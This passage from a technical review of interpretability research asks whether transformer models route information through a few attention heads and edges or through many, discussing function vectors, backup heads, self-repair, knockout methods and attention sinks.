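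*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same scoring rule in work on improving long-context models. The rule requires the most-attended token to be the same as the output, so it misses heads that retrieve information the model then puts in other words. The 50 retrieval heads in Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier came from a method designed to detect those heads too.

### Heads that carry a task

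A prompt can also convey an instruction by example. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a capable model continues with "small". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines which heads bring the task ("give the opposite") to the last position.

Todd and colleagues first ran the model on many prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last position. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

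$$\mathrm{CIE}(h) = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\ a_h := \bar{a}_h) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the shuffled prompt, $a_h$ is the head's output, and $\bar{a}_h$ is its average on intact prompts. They averaged these scores over many tasks and selected the top ten of GPT-J's 448 heads (2.2%). A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

Adding this one vector to the last position often makes the model do the task without any examples. Over six tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained only the query word, and from 39.1% to 90.8% when it contained shuffled examples. In Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 of its 5,120 heads raised accuracy on the query word alone from 8.2% to 83.8%. All of these figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten proper examples. In GPT-J, the vector from ten heads worked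 much better than the average of the whole residual stream at the last position, which gave an accuracy of only 9.5%.

The ten heads mainly attend to the answers in the examples, so a prompt with ten one-token answers has about 100 edges from these heads to the answers. This is in the same range as the estimate for recalled facts.

Triggering a task by adding a vector doesn't show that the model normally depends on the heads that produced it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by removing heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which are part of an older explanation for how models learn from examples. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The top 2% of heads by each measure hardly overlap, but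 heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed heads of one type while keeping the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. They chose the heads on one set of tasks and tested them on others, so the result probably isn't specific to the tasks used to choose the heads.

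A few heads are often enough to carry a task, but those heads may not be the only ones that can. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their output on a task differs from what they would add on ordinary text. On one task, its top ten shared only two heads with the ten that Todd and colleagues' method selects, yet both sets reached the same best score, 0.40, when used to transfer the task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found another group of heads that represent tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, largely separate from the top 20 function-vector heads.

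### Blocking edges in two or three heads

Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, made much narrower cuts. They used multiple-choice questions in which a cultural item may be associated with one of two people. For instance, a festival needs a presenter on Feng Shui and can choose the Chinese person, the Caucasian American or either. The benchmark counts the associated person as correct, but they take no position on whether that is the fair answer. They wanted to know how the model connects the item with the identity.

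They wrote 847 pairs of questions about 66 items. In the matching version, one of the two people has the associated identity. In the mismatched version, another identity replaces it and everything else stays the same. With $a$ and $b$ as the two people and $c$ as "either", they computed

$$S = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(a)+P(b)}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

They measure binding by the size of $\Delta S$, which is how much the model's tendency to choose a person increases when the associated identity is present.

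To find candidate heads, Floro and Benedetto measured how much each head attends from the identities in the answer options back to the item. They then used a sparse classifier to distinguish matching from mismatched questions based on these measurements, and it selected two or three heads per model. In those heads, they blocked only the edges from the associated identity to the item. If the identity has three tokens and the item has two, blocking them in three heads removes 18 edges. As controls, they blocked edges from the other identity in the same heads, and edges from the associated identity to the item in random heads from the same layers.

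| Change in binding | Associated identity, chat model | Associated identity, base model | Other identity, chat model | Random heads, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | −9.0% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | −13.8% | +5.6% | +0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | −14.5% | +5.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | −17.4% | +5.3% | −0.2% |

None of 400 random samples of heads had as large an effect as the selected ones. This isn't very surprising, since random heads may attend little from an identity to an item. The control with the other identity is more convincing. Cutting similar edges in the same heads slightly strengthens binding, so general disruption to those heads can't explain the result.

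But 76–91% of the binding remains after the cut. Floro and Benedetto regard their figures as a lower bound, because later layers may compensate and because their search would miss heads that carry the signal without attending in a distinctive way. The effect on chat models' written answers is also modest, as the share of cultural questions they answered with the associated identity fell by only 2.2–4.5 percentage points. The test is also somewhat circular, because it measures the same distinction between matching and mismatched questions that the heads had to make to be selected.

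I think this is good evidence that a few edges perform a specific function, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour depends on them.

### One head that does the work of its block

Mazaheri's *Gathered, Not Admitted* has the most extreme result for a single head. The main model is Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid with 64 layers. Every fourth layer uses ordinary attention and has 24 heads. The prompt contains a table that assigns letters to languages, followed by a passage, and asks which letter goes with the passage's language. The passage never names its language, so the model can't copy the answer from one place.

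Mazaheri ran the model on a second prompt with a passage in another language, then patched activations from that run into the end of the first prompt. A few layers later, a tool called the Jacobian lens converted the vector at the last position into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. Mazaheri measured how far the second language's name moved up in this ranking, as a fraction of the vocabulary.

In layer 39, patching head 15 alone moved it by 0.0194. Patching the output of all 24 heads or the entire residual stream moved it by 0.0193. But heads 13 and 14 each moved it about half as far on their own, and head 16 moved it twice as far as head 15 in the opposite direction. Mazaheri therefore calls head 15 "sufficient for the block's transport effect rather than uniquely necessary". Switching off head 15 lowered accuracy on the letter question by six percentage points, with a margin of error that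 includes zero.

The three numbers match closely partly because differences near the top of the ranking hardly show on this scale. On a logarithmic scale, the attention output accounts for 85% of the residual stream's effect. More importantly, a patch can make a language readable without changing the answer. In 80 pairs of prompts, patching the residual stream made the model choose the letter for the second language 29 times. Patching the attention output did so once, and patching head 15 never did, although the effects of all three patches on readability were within 12% of one another on the logarithmic scale.

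A single head can also move information through many edges. Patching the last twelve tokens of the passage transferred almost no information to the answer position, probably because clues to the language are spread over the whole passage. Head 15 may collect these clues through many edges, or read a summary of them at a position that Mazaheri didn't identify.

In a second task, in which the model tracks objects as they swap places, the effect was no longer concentrated on one head. Head 15 accounted for about a fifth of the residual stream's effect, and layers 39 and 48 contributed comparable amounts. This task also showed that results for single heads can be fragile. When Mazaheri changed which prompts supplied the patched activations, the number of significant components varied from 15 to 23 out of 42, and most of the components whose significance changed were single heads with small effects.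 The head-by-head comparison for the language task is based on only one such pairing of prompts.

### Why training might concentrate attention

Before training, a model has no specialised heads and its attention is nearly uniform, so each token in a text of $T$ tokens gets a weight of about $1/T$. If only one token matters for the prediction, it gets about 10% of a head's attention in a text of ten tokens and 0.1% in a text of 1,000. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses how this affects learning.

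In the toy task, the input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ numbers each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model takes a weighted average of the vectors and multiplies it by a matrix. It has to learn both the attention weights and the matrix.

Each depends on the other. Attending more to the right vector doesn't help until the matrix has begun to make use of it, so attention gets no learning signal at first. The matrix does get a signal, but a faint one, because the relevant vector is only $1/T$ of the mixture. Once the matrix has improved slightly, more attention to the right vector pays off, and this in turn makes the matrix learn faster. The error therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The time until it has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is approximately

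$$\tau_{\varepsilon} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

Doubling the length of the text slightly more than doubles the wait. If the relevant vector occurs $B$ times in the text, the wait is roughly $B$ times shorter, because the model no longer has to single out one position. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same plateau and sudden drop in small two-layer transformers, where the wait grew more slowly with the text's length $T$ (as $T^{0.8}$).

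This plausibly explains why a head would read from very few positions. It assumes that the answer depends on very few positions, which is true when the task is to find a needle in a haystack but less true when it is to identify a passage's language. The toy model also has only one attention head, so it can't explain why a trained model would use few heads out of a thousand for a task.

Yin and Steinhardt tracked heads during training and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and later changed their role, while no head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler copying pattern makes the more abstract one easier to learn. If so, heads that specialise early might have an advantage in taking on later roles, but this is a guess.

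### Ordinary text

Nearly all of these experiments use prompts with a fixed form, and performance on the IOI task can depend heavily on that form. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates in which only the wrong name occurs twice. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, so that both names were repeated, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. An extra mention of John, the wrong name, did not raise the error rate. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on prompts with varying names, places, objects and sentence patterns, although differences in scoring may partly explain the lower figure. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that few heads directly affected the output, but some of these didn't attend to the names.

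Function vectors transfer surprisingly well to new wording. In GPT-J, the vector for antonyms raised accuracy from zero to 61.1% on "When I think of x, I usually", which does not resemble a list of examples. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that vectors worked mainly when taken from the colon before an answer, and reports no success using them on a query without examples in Gemma 3 models. Ordinary instructions rarely have such a marker, so the model may gather information about the task differently when given them.

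The most realistic test involves retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B questions about recent news articles, which it couldn't have answered from memory. Masking retrieval heads reduced its score by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads made no significant difference. The heads clearly matter for real documents, but the model kept most of its score. The near-total dependence found in some needle tests therefore probably overstates how much a model relies on these heads when the relevant information is part of a coherent text.

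## The case for distributed routing

A model can spread the routing of one answer over many edges in three ways. Many heads may each add a little to the answer's score. Parallel routes may deliver the same information, so that any one of them is enough. The model may also self-repair, meaning that a component does little until another one fails and then makes up for part of the loss. In all three cases, an experimenter who cuts one edge at a time may find none that the answer depends on.

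### Surviving a cut

Researchers usually measure these effects on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that ten heads each add 0.5 to the gap between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival, for a total gap of 5. Removing any one head reduces the gap to 4.5. If only these two tokens compete, the right answer's probability falls from 99.3% to 98.9%, so no single head looks important. Yet removing all ten would make the two tokens equally likely.

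Suppose that either of two routes, A and B, is enough on its own, as in the second of Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuits. The component they feed adds 4 to the gap, and the rest of the model adds 1. Cutting one route has no effect, but cutting both lowers the gap from 5 to 1. If B is instead a dormant backup, A normally adds the 4 and B adds nothing, but B adds 3 if A is missing.

| Gap between the two logits | Nothing cut | A cut | B cut | Both cut | Extra damage from cutting both |
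|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of ten additive heads | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Interchangeable routes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| A main route and a dormant backup | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The last column is the damage from cutting both routes together minus the summed damage from cutting each one alone. It is zero for additive heads, where single cuts give a small but accurate measure of each head's effect. In the other two arrangements, single cuts miss most of the routes' effect.

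### Facts assembled by addition

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found additive routing in factual recall. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Their method, direct logit attribution, relies on the residual stream being a running sum. The conversion of that sum into logits is nearly linear, so one can convert each component's output separately and see which tokens it favors. They also split each head's output by the tokens it reads. If $N$ is the last position, the amount that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the logit of token $t$ by reading position $c$ is

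$$\frac{A^{\ell,h}_{Nc}\,\left(x_c^{\ell-1}W_V^{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}\right)\cdot E_t}{\sigma}$$

where $E_t$ is the row for token $t$ in the matrix that turns vectors into token scores, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the final normalisation. This is the direct contribution of a single attention edge. Chughtai and colleagues added up these contributions separately for the subject tokens and the relation tokens.

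"Summing Up the Facts" found attention heads that get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. These subject heads promote facts about the subject even if the question is about something else. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them promotes "basketball". Relation heads have the opposite ratio. When the prompt asks for a country, they promote many countries without favoring the right one, and the MLP sublayers at the last position do much the same. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. When the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy" gets the most total support because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country, so all of these sources promote it.

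Chughtai and colleagues use a simple example to show how such a sum can solve a problem that none of its parts can. They describe a model that has to recognise multiples of six. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by three, and a fixed bias subtracts 1.5. Six scores 0.5, four and nine score −0.5, and five scores −1.5, so only multiples of six have a positive score.

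Additive recall may also be why about a third of the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly had no extraction event.

But additive recall is weaker evidence against sparse routing than it may seem, because the subject heads and the relation heads mostly carry different information. Cutting a relation head removes some support for "Italy" only because it removes support for countries in general. Information about the Colosseum could therefore still reach the last position through very few edges. Mixed heads are more of a problem for the sparse-routing view. Even the information they read from the relation tokens often favors the right answer, apparently because information about the subject has already moved there. If so, information about the subject reaches the last position from at least two places. Chughtai and colleagues did not study that movement rigorously, and their dataset was small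 and handwritten. They also counted a prompt as correct if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens.

They make a related criticism of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between "Mary" and "John", which cancels out anything that raises both names equally and so leaves out the components that make GPT-2 small predict a name at all. An edge count based on this gap will be too low if the question is how the model produces "Mary" rather than any other word.

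### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early example of self-repair. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model and so rewards spare capacity. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

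McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of every layer in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much a layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer, and they measured how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output at the last position with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm later layers that build on it.

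This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they removed an earlier attention layer, which they call the hydra effect. Late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less once the attention that had promoted the answer was gone. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit may therefore lower the logit by only 0.6.

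Only the compensation from attention looks like information taking another route. The MLPs compensate by suppressing the answer less, which doesn't require information to reach the last position by another path. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention in layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs. The 70% figure therefore overstates how much information the model reroutes. The experiments also removed whole layers, so they don't show how many heads or edges compensated.

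It isn't clear why a model would learn to keep working after damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would reward robustness, but they haven't tested this.

A much smaller model shows a similar tolerance. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a ten-layer model without MLPs to continue number sequences, then corrupted parts of its input. Switching off four, six or all eight heads in a single layer left its accuracy close to normal. However, this accuracy is averaged over layers, so it could hide one layer that matters a lot.

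### Removing heads together

The table above suggests that backup heads can be found by removing the main heads first and then checking which other heads have become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a search method and tries it on the IOI circuit.

To measure the repair, they first removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small. The gap between the right and the wrong name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. We would expect this if the routes were partly interchangeable, but not if they were purely additive.

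To find such heads without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues score each candidate $u$ by how much its importance grows when a chosen set $S$ is missing:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ from the intact model, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after $S$ has already been removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Irrelevant heads and heads that matter equally in both conditions score about zero, while backup heads score high.

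With the name movers as $S$, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method found the backups no better than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular and not to damage in general. The best method using only the intact model achieved 67%. Gong and colleagues also prove that such methods can fail completely, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed.

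A growing contribution doesn't prove that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs. With the backups unable to respond, the gap fell by a further 0.57. When they instead held the top eight heads from their own ranking, it fell by 0.90, so the known backups are probably not the only heads involved in the repair.

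The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. The score agreed with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve tests across four types of heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. In eight other models, the heads selected by the method completed a known circuit better than random heads did, but they beat a more demanding control, each model's next-best induction heads, in only five.

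### Repair and model size

Self-repair may also become less effective as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed retrieval heads from several models in order of importance while the models completed IOI sentences. After each removal, they compared the direct contribution that the removed heads had made, $D$, with the actual fall in the gap between the two names, $H$. The two are related by

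$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where $R$ is the gain from copy-suppression heads, $B$ the net gain from all other remaining heads and MLPs, and $N$ the effect of the final normalisation. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that the model is about to repeat, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 small. When the retrieval heads promote "Mary" less, these heads have less to suppress.

After losing its ten most important retrieval heads, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 of the lost logits. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and weaker suppression supplied 0.32. When many more heads were removed, their contributions added up to more than the original logit gap, yet the model still scored the right name higher on average.

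Gupta and colleagues then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order. They adjusted the damage so that each model lost a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Gain from suppression heads | Gain from other heads | Gain from MLPs and normalisation | Actual fall in the gap | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
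| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcompensated for the damage, so their preference for the right name grew. The 410M model did this mostly by suppressing the name less, which isn't a spare route, while the 1B and 1.4B models relied on other heads. The three largest models repaired less than half of the damage. This weakens the argument that self-repair shows large models must have redundant routes, although even the largest model here, at 12 billion parameters, is no longer considered large.

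The net gain in the largest models may be small because some heads helped while others made things worse. Gupta and colleagues suggest this explanation but leave it to future work. In the 12B model, it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful responses, compared with one head in the 1B model. Holding those 34 heads at their normal outputs increased the damage by 0.30 logits, even though the net gain from all the other heads was only 0.07.

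Gupta and colleagues' selection of retrieval heads also gives some idea of how many heads take part in the intact model. In Pythia-2.8B, 283 of 1,024 heads (28%) qualified, compared with the 3–6% that Wu and colleagues found in other models. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues also counted attention from a repeated name to its first occurrence. A head can also attend to the right name without contributing much to the answer. Still, 28% is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a few heads ever attend to the relevant word.

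### Alternative paths for the same fact

The work on IOI concerns information that is in the prompt. For facts that a model recalls from memory, the most direct evidence of redundancy comes from Hochman and colleagues, who studied how the vector at a name changes from layer to layer. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 facts with one-token answers that the model got right.

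They first found the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. Their "lock" operation copies the vector at "Angela Merkel" from one layer's output into the same position in all higher layers. If the model still completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German", no later processing of the name is necessary. On average, this was already true after layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

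They then looked for layers that the model could skip on the way there. This requires a second prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates. The "isolate" operation sends Merkel's vector only through a chosen set of layers, passing the output of each chosen layer to the next. The layers in between receive the vector for Gates, so any word that attends to the name's position there gets information about the wrong person. If the model still answers "German", it does not need the skipped layers.

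The search always tries the longest jump first. In the Merkel example, jumping from the start to layer 5 made the model answer "English", so the search used layer 4 instead. From there it could jump to layer 8, which completed what Hochman and colleagues call the primary path. To find an alternative, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end as early as the "lock" test had indicated. They found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen.

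| Average | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the path, counting the initial vector | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Layer where the path is complete | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Layers skipped per jump | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one also produced another working path. The paper treats its results as a lower bound on redundancy because the search keeps only one path for each starting condition and may miss many others.

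Two paths count as different even if they share some layers, however, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four facts in five have two entirely separate paths. The alternatives do use deeper layers overall, but where they end depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier vector instead of Gates's, the alternatives in LLaMA were about as long as before but ended almost four layers later on average.

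The study mostly traces layers at the name, not the edges from there to the last position, but one experiment is relevant to delivery. Hochman and colleagues gave later words Gates's vector to read in one layer of the path at a time, while Merkel's vector continued along the path as usual. For 50% of LLaMA's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass the right information to later words. For alternative paths, the figures were 81% and 82%. So for many facts, later words have to read the name while the model is still working on it, as well as the finished vector, which implies edges in more than one layer.

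### Text that a model has memorised

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, study a different kind of recall, in which a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its opening tokens, exactly reproduced the next stretch of the same length. They then trained an on/off switch for each head to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

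In GPT-2 XL, the trained switches turned off 729 of 1,200 attention heads. With 32-token prompts, the number of memorised passages fell from 5,540 to 473 (91.5%). The model also became slightly better at predicting held-out Wikipedia text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the switches on another benchmark, LAMBADA, they turned off a different set of 558 heads, which reduced memorised passages by 80%. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism and doesn't depend on a narrow set of heads.

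The conclusion may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Two sets of 729 and 558 heads out of 1,200 must have at least 87 heads in common, which could include a small critical group. Removing random heads as a comparison damaged the model so badly that its failure to recite passages means little. The counts for random removal in GPT-2 XL also look like an error, because they are identical in both experiments even though the number of removed heads differs.

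If memorisation is spread out, it must be spread in a fragile way. If the routes were interchangeable, many passages should survive the loss of half the heads. Additive contributions fit the results better, because verbatim recall needs the right token at every step and a smaller lead makes an error more likely. Removing the heads cut the gap between GPT-2 XL's two highest logits from 7.7 to 3.9 on memorised passages, but only from 2.0 to 1.8 on other text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also found that, on memorised text, more heads put nearly all of their attention on the same position. Information would then travel along many edges but between few pairs of positions, though some of this agreement between heads may only reflect GPT-2's heavy reliance on the first position. They describe their evidence for the mechanism as correlational.

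### Where facts can be edited

If a fact had a single location in a model, that should also be the best place to change it. Researchers have often tested claims about where a fact is located by editing the weights there, for example to make the model give French as Merkel's mother tongue. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues object that a successful edit doesn't show that edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, that changing the answer requires editing that location, or that no other location would work better. Hochman and colleagues summarise the paper's results as showing that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where standard methods locate it.

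Hochman and colleagues think the mismatch may arise because the model needs several processing steps. If Merkel's vector must pass through layers 4 and 8 before the model can answer, an edit that alters either step may change the answer, wherever the knowledge is stored. This is plausible, but they did no editing experiments to test it.

The mismatch is therefore only weak evidence for distributed routing, because a single unbranched chain of necessary steps could also be edited at several places. Successful edits are equally weak evidence for sparse routing. An edit could succeed even if several routes still deliver "German", because the new answer may only have to outweigh the old one.

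### Routes in use and routes in reserve

A defender of sparse routing can accept most of these findings and reply that the normal route may be narrow even if the model has spare ones. Hochman and colleagues' primary paths are shorter than the alternatives and finish much earlier. Their "lock" test also shows that the model can answer without further processing of the name once the primary path is complete. Spare routes also often fail to preserve the answer. Niwa and colleagues changed more than half of the answers by removing about a tenth of the edges between two positions, which would be surprising if good substitutes were always available.

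This reply works well against dormant backups but not against additive contributions. In the example with ten heads, all ten contribute every time the model answers. The backups in GPT-2 small are somewhere in between, because they already contributed 0.57 to the gap before anyone removed the name movers.

To tell whether a route is in use or merely available, an experimenter has to test it while the rest of the model works normally. Direct logit attribution is a good start because it measures contributions without removing anything, but it misses routes that influence the answer only through later components. For those, the experimenter can use path patching to replace "Mary" with another name along a single route. The output should stay the same if the route is dormant and shift towards the new name if it is active, unless a later component does not use the new name because another route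 still delivers "Mary".

Cutting a route and its suspected substitute together shows that the model can fall back on the substitute, but not that it normally uses it. Gong and colleagues instead cut the main route while holding the substitute at its normal output, which shows how much of the repair depends on the substitute's response. Subtracting this repair gives a better estimate of what the main route contributed before the cut.

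Nobody seems to have done the corresponding test for the alternative paths in LLaMA and Qwen. Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the models use the deeper layers to process a name in an undisturbed run or these paths are just leftovers from training.

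## What blocking an edge can show

Attention knockout provides much of the evidence for sparse routing, especially in factual recall. But a large drop in probability can have causes other than missing information, and the drop can be small even when the model normally uses the blocked route. Both problems have at least partial remedies.

### Where the blocked weight goes

Blocking one edge strengthens others because the softmax rescales the remaining weights. If a head reads from three positions with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the second raises the other two to 0.857 and 0.143, an increase of 43% each.

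Let $w$ be the blocked weight, $v$ the vector that the blocked source would deliver at full weight, and $o$ the head's normal output. The remaining sources contribute $o - wv$, and the softmax divides this by $1-w$. The change in the head's output is therefore

$$o_{\text{blocked}} - o = \frac{w}{1-w}\,(o - v)$$

A knockout thus measures how much the blocked source's vector differs from the head's average over all sources. If every source sent the same vector, blocking any one of them would change nothing.

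The main alternative is value zeroing, which keeps all the attention weights but sets the chosen source's value vector to zero. This changes the output by $-wv$, removing exactly what the source contributed. Geva and colleagues say value zeroing has effectively the same blocking effect as their knockout. Both methods stop the source's information, but only value zeroing leaves the other sources' weights unchanged. If both give similar results, redistributed attention weight probably isn't the cause.

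Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, made this comparison in a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time, using one token per action. The success rate was 3.2 percentage points higher with attention to the first and last action tokens blocked, and 2.8 points higher with their values zeroed. Neither change was clearly different from zero, so redistribution seems to have made little difference for these two tokens.

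### Attention sinks

Redistribution matters most when the blocked source is an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that the first token has the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, so putting the weight on a token that carries little information lets the head do almost nothing.

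*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for a simple task, in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it attended to ordinary tokens instead, it would have to erase their content to output zero, and then it would have nothing to average at the trigger. For deeper models, the proof is weaker and guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one position. With ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one, a model can solve the task without a sink.

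Real heads can behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

Suppose such an idle head gives the sink a weight of 0.9 and two ordinary tokens 0.06 and 0.04. Blocking the sink raises the other weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the head reads ten times as much from each token. Blocking the token with weight 0.06 raises the other token's weight only from 0.04 to 0.043, because nearly all of the freed weight goes to the sink. A sink therefore limits the side effects of most knockouts, but blocking the sink itself can be very disruptive.

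This may be why the first position mattered so much in the experiments by Geva and colleagues. In GPT-J, blocking attention to the relation words in layers 5–20 lowered the answer's probability by about 20% when the first position was also blocked, but by less than 5% when it wasn't. Most of the apparent effect of the relation words in those layers therefore came from blocking the first position.

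The simplest remedy is to leave edges to sinks unblocked, but the experimenter has to find the sinks first. Su and colleagues note that punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can be sinks too. A sink may also do more than its small value vector suggests. In the robot model, the first input token had the high attention and small value vector typical of a sink, yet zeroing that vector raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another.

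### Leakage and the width of the window

If an experimenter blocks the last position's attention to the subject only in layer 20, the last position can still read the subject in layer 19 or 21. Geva and colleagues call this problem "information leakage" and block a window of layers to prevent it. A window doesn't stop every leak, because other words can read the subject before the window begins and pass the information on.

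They tried windows of 1 to 21 layers and usually found the same two peaks, one for the relation and one for the subject. But in GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation words in a single layer had no noticeable effect, while wider windows did substantial damage. They suggest that several layers may process this information. The damage generally grew with the width of the window, as expected on either view of routing, because a wider window removes more edges. For a two-token subject in GPT-2 XL, there are 50 edges from the last position to the subject in one layer and 1,050 in 21 layers.

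*Progressive Cramming* (2026) avoids having to choose a width. It replaces a longer text with a single trained vector at the start of Llama-3.1-8B's prompt. Besides blocking attention to this vector in one layer at a time, it blocks all layers from the first up to layer $k$, and then all layers from $k$ to the last, for different values of $k$. On a factual prompt, blocking the layers up to $k$ would show how late the model can start attending to the subject and still answer, and blocking the layers from $k$ onward would show how early it can stop.

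These tests still block every head, so they can't show how many edges matter within a layer. One way to find out would be to cut random halves of the edges in an effective window and measure the damage in logits:

- If one edge is critical, about half of the cuts will do all the damage and the rest almost none.
- If hundreds of edges contribute equally, every cut will do about half the damage.
- If many edges can substitute for one another, most of these cuts will do little.

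Knocking out the whole window can't distinguish between the first two cases. Niwa and colleagues removed the edges of a selected tenth of the heads, which comes closer because it compares subsets within the same pair of positions.

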